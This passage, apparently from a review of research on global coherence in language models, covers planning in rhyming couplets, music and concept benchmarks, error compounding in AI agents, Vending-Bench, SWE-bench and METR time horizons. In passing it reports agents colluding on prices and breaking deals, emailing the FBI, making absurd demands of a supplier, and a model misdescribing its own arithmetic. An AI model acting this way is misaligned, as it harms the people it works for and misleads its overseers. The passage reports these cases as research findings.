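The Othello model keeps track of the past, but a coherent piece may also require a model to prepare for something later. The best-known evidence that models can do this comes from rhyming couplets. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It completed the couplet with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit".

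A language model writes one word at a time, so it could wait until the end of a line to look for a rhyme. To test whether one plans ahead, researchers trained a second network to approximate the model's calculations using 30 million "features", each of which tends to become active for one recognizable concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

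The researchers then suppressed these features and activated one for "green". This changed the predicted last word, but only when they did it at the line break. When the model rewrote the whole line, it also chose different earlier words so that the new ending made sense. In 25 other poems, they activated either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in that word 70% of the time.

This is good evidence that the model can choose a rhyme early and write towards it, but weaker evidence about how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other poems, they could not tell whether the model had not planned a word or their method had missed it.

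Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, something inside the model causes a particular word to appear later. In backward planning, it also shapes the words that come before that word. In their simplest test, the model has to predict the next word after "Someone who handles financial records is". The right choice is "an" only because "accountant" comes next.

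Hanna and Ameisen tested open Qwen-3 models of several sizes. The smallest always chose "a", while the version with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Suppressing the larger model's features for the planned noun made it worse at choosing "an", so the planned noun was influencing the article. On couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but Hanna and Ameisen found no backward planning.

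In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the intervention at the line break on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Activating a rhyme word there usually made the model start the new line with that word and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin could change the rhyme only by intervening just before the model had to produce it, which is compatible with improvisation.

Jacopin had used a different method to find features, and might have picked the wrong ones. But in another test, which did not rely on features, he replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that needed a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. He concludes that the original finding does not extend to models this small, not that it was wrong.

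The longest plan found in these experiments therefore extended one line of verse ahead, or seven words in the carrot poem. None of the experiments tested the strongest models of 2026, which may plan further ahead. The experiments also looked only for plans that a model does not write down. A model that reasons in words before answering can write an outline for a whole novel and then only has to refer back to it.

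*What's the plan?* (2026) describes a way to measure backward planning that would also suit music. The test removes the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second line, then has the model supply the missing word. If the model still finds a word with the right rhyme, the rest of the second line must have been leading to that rhyme. Researchers could delete a piece's opening and its final chord, then check whether the remaining bars lead back to the home key.

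### Music questions that models can answer without listening

Looking inside a model requires access to its activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Anyone can ask it questions, but the answers may rely on less information than they seem to. Weck, Manco and colleagues (2024) built *MuChoMusic*, a set of 1,187 multiple-choice questions about 644 recordings, for models that accept both sound and text. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

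Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Really Listening?*, gave the questions to language models without the recordings. The best scored 56%, matching or beating most of the audio models. Audio models also scored above chance when the researchers replaced the music with random noise. If a question mentions a gentle lullaby, for example, a model can rule out distorted guitars from the text alone.

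Zang and colleagues then wrote wrong answers that would seem plausible from the text alone. On the revised questions, text-only models fell to chance, and audio models did much worse when given noise instead of music. A correct answer is therefore better evidence that a model used the audio, but it doesn't show that the model tracked the song's form, because many questions about instruments or mood can be answered from a few seconds of audio.

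*The MUSE Benchmark* (Carone, Roman and Ripollés, 2025) tested musical perception more directly. It compared four audio models with 200 people on ten tasks, including tests of key and metre. Gemini Pro did well on basic tasks, but two open models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, scored at or near chance. All four models did worse than expert musicians. These models are no longer current, but Hawley's more recent paper reports that large audio-language models do much worse than small specialized programs on many simple musical tasks.

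Researchers could adapt the scrambling method to test how a model answers questions about musical form. They could ask the model whether a song's last chorus returns in its original key, then move only that chorus to another key and ask again. A model that gave the same answer both times would not have based it on the key.

### Defining a concept and then applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. The test covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, the Nash equilibrium and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept and then did three tasks: deciding whether something was an example of it, writing an example that met extra requirements, and editing a text or game so that it became an example or stopped being one.

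Mancoridis and colleagues base the test on their argument that a model could pass an exam designed for people and still misunderstand the concept. They call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly without understanding the concept. They treat a definition as a keystone because, for example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. They use the term potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend, for cases where a model passes the keystone questions but fails elsewhere.

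The models defined 94% of the concepts correctly. When they had given a correct definition, they still made many mistakes in applying it:

| Task | Published potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizing examples | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for recognizing examples is double the share of wrong answers, so a rate of 1 means guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger. This is a fair complaint about the first row, but the post also halves the rates in the other two rows, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled.

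The post's more serious objection is that nobody gave the tasks to people. Students often memorize definitions they can't apply, so people may show some of the same gap. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would be unlikely to make, but they selected these examples, so the examples don't show how often people would fail.

The tasks may also have measured more than understanding. Gemini 2.0 failed on every example it wrote for game theory, but on only 17% for literature and 18% for psychology. The game theory tasks could require every number in a table of payoffs to be different, or a player to choose an action with a specified probability. A model could understand the concept and still fail to meet these conditions. Game theory also supplied about 80% of the answers in the editing task. In psychology, the answers counted as correct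 were experts' majority votes about Reddit posts, some of which were probably ambiguous.

Another of their tests doesn't require knowing the right answer. A model writes an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later judges what it wrote. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so less than 2% of the time. Language models can therefore avoid much of the inconsistency that GPT-4o showed.

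In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) extended this method to 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Agreement depended heavily on the model and the test. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, models averaged 0.89 when they checked a single valid example they had written, but 0.60 when they checked a list of them.

A model can also be consistent and wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the scores with a collection of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, and found that the more consistent models tended to repeat more of them. The comparison covers only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. A model that tends to say yes would also look consistent when asked whether its own example is valid, and Mancoridis and Hitzig accept that they have not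 fully separated this tendency from real consistency.

### Why producing, recognizing and describing come apart

Producing a musical form, recognizing it and describing it make different demands. A songwriter who has written only AABA songs can produce that form perfectly by habit. To recognize it in other people's songs, the songwriter has to follow unfamiliar tunes and notice when a section returns in a changed form. Describing it also takes words such as "section" and "bridge", which someone can learn from a book without being able to hear the form. The nonmusicians in Cassano-Coleman's study showed part of this pattern. They predicted continuations as well as musicians did but were worse at saying how much the music had been scrambled.

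The separation can also occur in the other direction. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes that people with certain clinical profiles can correctly say what someone else believes but fail to use this to predict what that person will do. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) found a similar gap in language models that answered without reasoning first. They often chose poor actions in a game that depended on what other players knew, but when asked directly what a teammate knew, they were right 95% of the time.

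There are further reasons why a model may be able to do a task but not explain it. Many music generators produce only sound, so they cannot answer a question about form, however well they organize a song. Hawley writes that "implicit encoding is not articulation". Even a model that can answer may have learned to explain a task separately from learning to do it.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another, then combining the two to get 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. People explain addition this way in writing, and the model had learned to explain from what people write. Similarly, a model that composed a sonata could give a textbook account of why the opening theme returned in the home key, regardless of what had caused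 the return.

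## Long tasks carried out by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools to take an action, such as sending an email or editing a file, and receives the result before choosing its next action. A long job can take thousands of actions, and it can go wrong even if each action is sensible given the last few. Agents are useful for studying coherence because many of their jobs have a clear measure of success, such as the money left in a bank account.

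### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, meaning a mistake on one doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another, the agent's chance of succeeding is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 50% chance, it would need to get each step right about 99.3% of the time.

| Reliability per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps before the chance of success falls below 50% |
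| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.3% | 50% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) shows that an agent that gets each step right with probability p can complete a task of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would look like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same probability of success. Short tests can therefore understate progress on long tasks.

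The same arithmetic can also make long tasks look more hopeless than they are. It assumes that the error rate never changes and that agents never fix their mistakes, neither of which is generally true. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

### Fixing mistakes and repeating them

If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake. Its chance of completing 100 steps without one rises from 37% to 90%. Programming agents often catch and fix mistakes by running their code and reading the error messages.

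Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Each model got a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. If "apple" was 12 and "chair" was −5, the correct total was 12 after "apple" and 7 after "chair".

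Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, that chance would have fallen to 50% only at about turn 69, so its accuracy must have dropped during the task.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong. They scored each new answer by whether it correctly updated the previous total, so starting from a wrong total did not count against the model. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models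 with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but past errors still lowered their accuracy.

Suppose self-conditioning raises an agent's error rate from 1% to 10% after its first mistake. Over 100 steps, the agent would make 4.3 mistakes on average, compared with one if the rate had stayed at 1%. The chance of a run with no mistakes is 37% either way, because self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake. It therefore matters most in tasks where an agent could otherwise recover from that mistake.

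Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. Hiding all but the most recent turns also helped a model that did not reason, which works here because only the latest total matters. An agent writing a piece of music that has to end in its opening key would lose track of that key if its early turns were hidden.

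The models could look up numbers and add two numbers almost perfectly, but they did worse when they had to keep a running total. The main difficulty therefore seems to be keeping track of a changing state. Stronger models could keep a running total for much longer. When the researchers supplied all the words at once and let the models reason, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. Both 2025 models have since been replaced.

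It is harder to tell how often self-conditioning causes failures in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like self-conditioning. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't find another approach.

### A year of selling drinks and snacks

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents can run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers through a search engine, orders products by email, sets prices, restocks the machine and collects the cash. It instructs a second agent to do the physical jobs. None of this is difficult, but a run can last 2,000 messages and use about 25 million tokens. The agent's context includes only the most recent 30,000 tokens, but it can store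 information in a notepad and two databases.

The score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person played for five hours. These are some of the results:

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
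| Human | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept track of stock and average daily sales and worked out that weekends were busier, but in its worst run it sold nothing. The human player played only once, so we can't compare how consistent people and models were, although the player thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however many times they played.

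Most of the collapses began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent treated the goods as already delivered on the morning of that date. It told its assistant to restock the machine, and the assistant reported that there was nothing to stock. Waiting until later in the day would have solved the problem, but the agent usually turned to something unrelated and seldom returned to the task.

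What happened next varied. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent announced that the business had closed, treated the continuing $2 fee as theft, and wrote to the FBI. The agent still had $476. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent spent about 1,300 messages writing that it would use a tool without calling it in the right format. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and eventually demanded $30,926.50 within one second. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up but later noticed the date on an old email, restocked and made some sales.

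A small departure from the expected course was enough to derail a run that had been going well, just as forced detours made the taxi models fail.

### Whether the models ran out of memory

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the growing amount of text in the model's context window could explain the collapses. If so, sales would tend to stop while the 30,000-token window was filling up.

| Model | Days until memory was full | Days until sales stopped |
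| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |

Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped long before its memory filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the date memory filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.17 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.56 to 0.75). This counts against the idea that growing input was the whole problem, but nine averages are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

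These dates also don't rule out the opposite problem, lost context. Once the memory is full, every new message pushes out an old one, so a collapse on day 102 could result from information lost on day 60. Better evidence comes from another experiment, in which GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of memory than with 30,000 or 10,000. If it had failed mainly because it forgot things, more memory should have helped. However, that experiment tested one weak model, and results varied widely between runs.

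### Scores on the newer version

All the models in the 2025 experiment are now outdated. Andon Labs, which Backlund and Petersson founded, has since released a harder version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a full simulated year with dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the average final bank balance over five runs.

*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) describes a simulation in which three models ran competing vending machines on the same street for a year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models could email each other and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

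Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year of Vending-Bench 2, and Epoch AI notes that even top models capture only a small fraction of this. Andon Labs calculated the figure from about $206 a day for 302 days, not from a person's results over a year. The estimate also assumes one machine without competitors, so it is not directly comparable with Opus 5's $11,182. Still, an agent that avoids collapse for a year shows a kind of coherence that the 2025 models often lacked, and it may fall short of the estimate because it negotiates badly or sets poor prices.

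### Why an agent failed

A low final balance does not show what went wrong. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark for vending agents, makes the same point about final outcomes in general and measures separate parts of the operation at individual sites. An agent might lose track of its goal, lack a skill, have a poor tool, or lose access to a fact it needs. Researchers can test for each cause by changing one thing and rerunning the task from just before the failure.

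| Possible cause | What to change | What would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost goal | Repeat the goal | The agent returns to useful work |
| Lack of skill | Give it the difficult step alone, with a fresh start | It still fails |
| Tool limits | Carry out its requests correctly by hand | The task now succeeds |
| Lost context | Supply the missing fact | It makes the right decision |

The Vending-Bench runs contain likely examples of several kinds of failure. GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human player but charged too little, which looks like a lack of skill. Failing to call a tool in the right format is a problem with tool use, even if it began late in a long run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a summary in its notepad every day but never reread one, so it could have lost facts it had saved.

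In the FBI episode, the agent had a false picture of its situation, and everything it had written since the missed delivery supported that picture. It had not simply forgotten its goal. Whenever it stopped using tools, an automatic message told it to continue its mission, and it replied that the business no longer existed.

A version of the test without the daily fee provides a more likely example of an agent losing its goal. This version should have been easier, but GPT-4o mini sold no more than before. It seemed to get stuck repeatedly waiting for the next day when it could have been ordering stock. An agent can also keep its stated goal but give another one priority. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that agents running real shops handled small tasks well but regularly put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One agent offered happy-hour credits that amounted to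 lending money on terrible terms.

### Code that passes its tests

Software provides another way to separate a locally acceptable result from one that fits the whole. Programmers propose changes to a shared project in pull requests, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses 500 real problems from open-source projects. It grades an agent's solutions with automated tests, without review by a maintainer.

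For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of the projects whether they would accept 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the AI approval rates by 0.68. A model with a raw rate of 34% would therefore score 50%.

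Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when the automated grader did. Some rejected changes were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not really solve the problem.

The first two complaints concern how a change relates to the rest of a project, so a test that checks only the requested behaviour can easily miss them. A change that doesn't solve the problem is a more ordinary failure, and a better test might have caught it. The experiment also gives little evidence about long tasks, because the human solutions changed only about 17 lines on average.

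METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code, because each model had only one attempt, while human programmers usually get comments and try again. Maintainers also judged old problems without their usual automatic checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found some evidence that the gap between the two standards was growing, but that evidence disappeared when it included only the models that were the best available when they were released.

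Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests written for one particular change can reject a different solution that works. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked.

In some benchmarks from 2026, agents repeatedly extend their own code, which tests whether their early decisions can accommodate later changes. For example, an agent might write a program for household accounts that assumes in forty places that every amount is in pounds. The program passes all the tests. When asked to add a euro account, the agent adds a special case in each of the forty places, and the program passes again. By the time someone asks for historical exchange rates, the special cases may contradict each other.

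An agent may fail at the last request simply because the request is hard. Researchers could check this with a locally matched comparison, giving the same agent the same request twice, once with its own code and once with a well-organized program that does the same things. If the agent succeeds only with the well-organized program, its earlier decisions caused the failure.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR measures or estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It has an AI agent try the tasks and fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which usually falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

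METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them at the same time. METR wants tasks that cannot be split up in this way, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Time horizons are therefore relevant to global coherence, although a task can also take people a long time because it needs rare knowledge.

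The horizons have grown very quickly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the set. In May, METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

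METR then added harder tasks and published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week was at the upper end of what Cotra had expected, since she had given models about a one in five chance of exceeding it by the end of 2026.

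Two reanalyses suggest that the direction of the trend is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

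The time horizon data show another way the simple arithmetic fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt were a coin flip, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result all six times. Many of GPT-5's failures must therefore have depended on something about the task, such as a skill it lacked, rather than on random slips.

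Real work may also be harder than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and can usually be checked automatically. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, he calculates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

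Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from an index of benchmark scores, and METR did not measure it. Some requests from staff may also have been impossible for anyone to fulfill. But these problems may not explain all of such a large gap, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. An agent with a one-week horizon on well-specified software tasks cannot necessarily take over a week of an employee's work.

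### Complete freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, comes closer to ordinary paid work by giving agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. It measures how often evaluators judge the agent's result to be at least as good as the freelancer's. This standard applies to the finished product, so a project can fail even if most of its parts are fine.

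The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who concluded from the 2025 result that agents could do isolated tasks but not whole projects would have had to revise that view within 13 months.

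Reliability at each step may have improved much less than the overall success rate. If every project had 100 independent steps, a success rate of 2.5% would require 96.4% reliability per step, and 41.3% would require 99.1%. The error rate per step would have fallen to about a quarter of its earlier level. Real projects are not this uniform, and some of the gain probably came from new skills and better tools. Success on the index therefore shows that an agent can produce a complete piece of work, but not how much of the improvement came from better coherence.

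Fable 5.2 still fell short on almost 59% of the projects. As with Vending-Bench, someone would have to examine the failures one by one to find out how many involve coherence.

### When correct steps guarantee the whole

Mathematical proof is an important exception to the problem of local fluency. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The permanent is a number calculated from a square table of numbers, and VP ≠ VNP means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

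Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If every step does, and the last line is the stated theorem, then the theorem is true. Even a proof thousands of lines long therefore needs no separate test of coherence. A step that uses an earlier result must name it, however far back it is, and Lean checks that the result justifies the step.

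A proof is correct if every step follows the rules and the steps lead to the theorem. The piano piece can follow the rules in every bar and still end in the wrong key, because the rules for each bar do not depend on the opening key.

A checker can also make a model much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose a model gets each step of a proof right 99% of the time, and may try again up to twice when Lean rejects a step. It fails only if it is wrong three times in a row, which happens once in a million steps if the attempts are independent. The chance of completing 10,000 steps is then about 99%, compared with practically zero without the checker.

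This example makes proof sound easier than it is, because Lean checks whether each step is valid but doesn't show which valid steps are worth taking. A program could produce true statements forever without getting closer to proving VP ≠ VNP, much as a piece of music can be pleasant from moment to moment but have no overall direction. People also have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, since Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. If the statement is the intended one and the proof is valid, the theorem is true however the model found the proof.

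### Work without an automatic check

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and its training favours the successful ones. Models can learn a lot this way from tasks that a program can grade. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), this method has driven improvements in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

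METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

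That gap is different from the one between short and long tasks. Scoring a philosophical argument may take only a few minutes, while a proof of VP ≠ VNP is long and intricate. If length were the main obstacle, models should have done better at scoring the argument. Poor results on open-ended tasks may reflect poor judgment, at any length, about what is good or interesting, so they are weak evidence that models lose track of the whole.

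Many jobs fall between these extremes, because a program can check some of their global requirements. An agent composing a piano piece could use a program to compare the opening and closing keys, then rewrite the ending until they match. It could then fix missing tonal closure as easily as a failed software test. The agent would still have to decide whether the middle section builds toward anything, which no existing program can reliably check.
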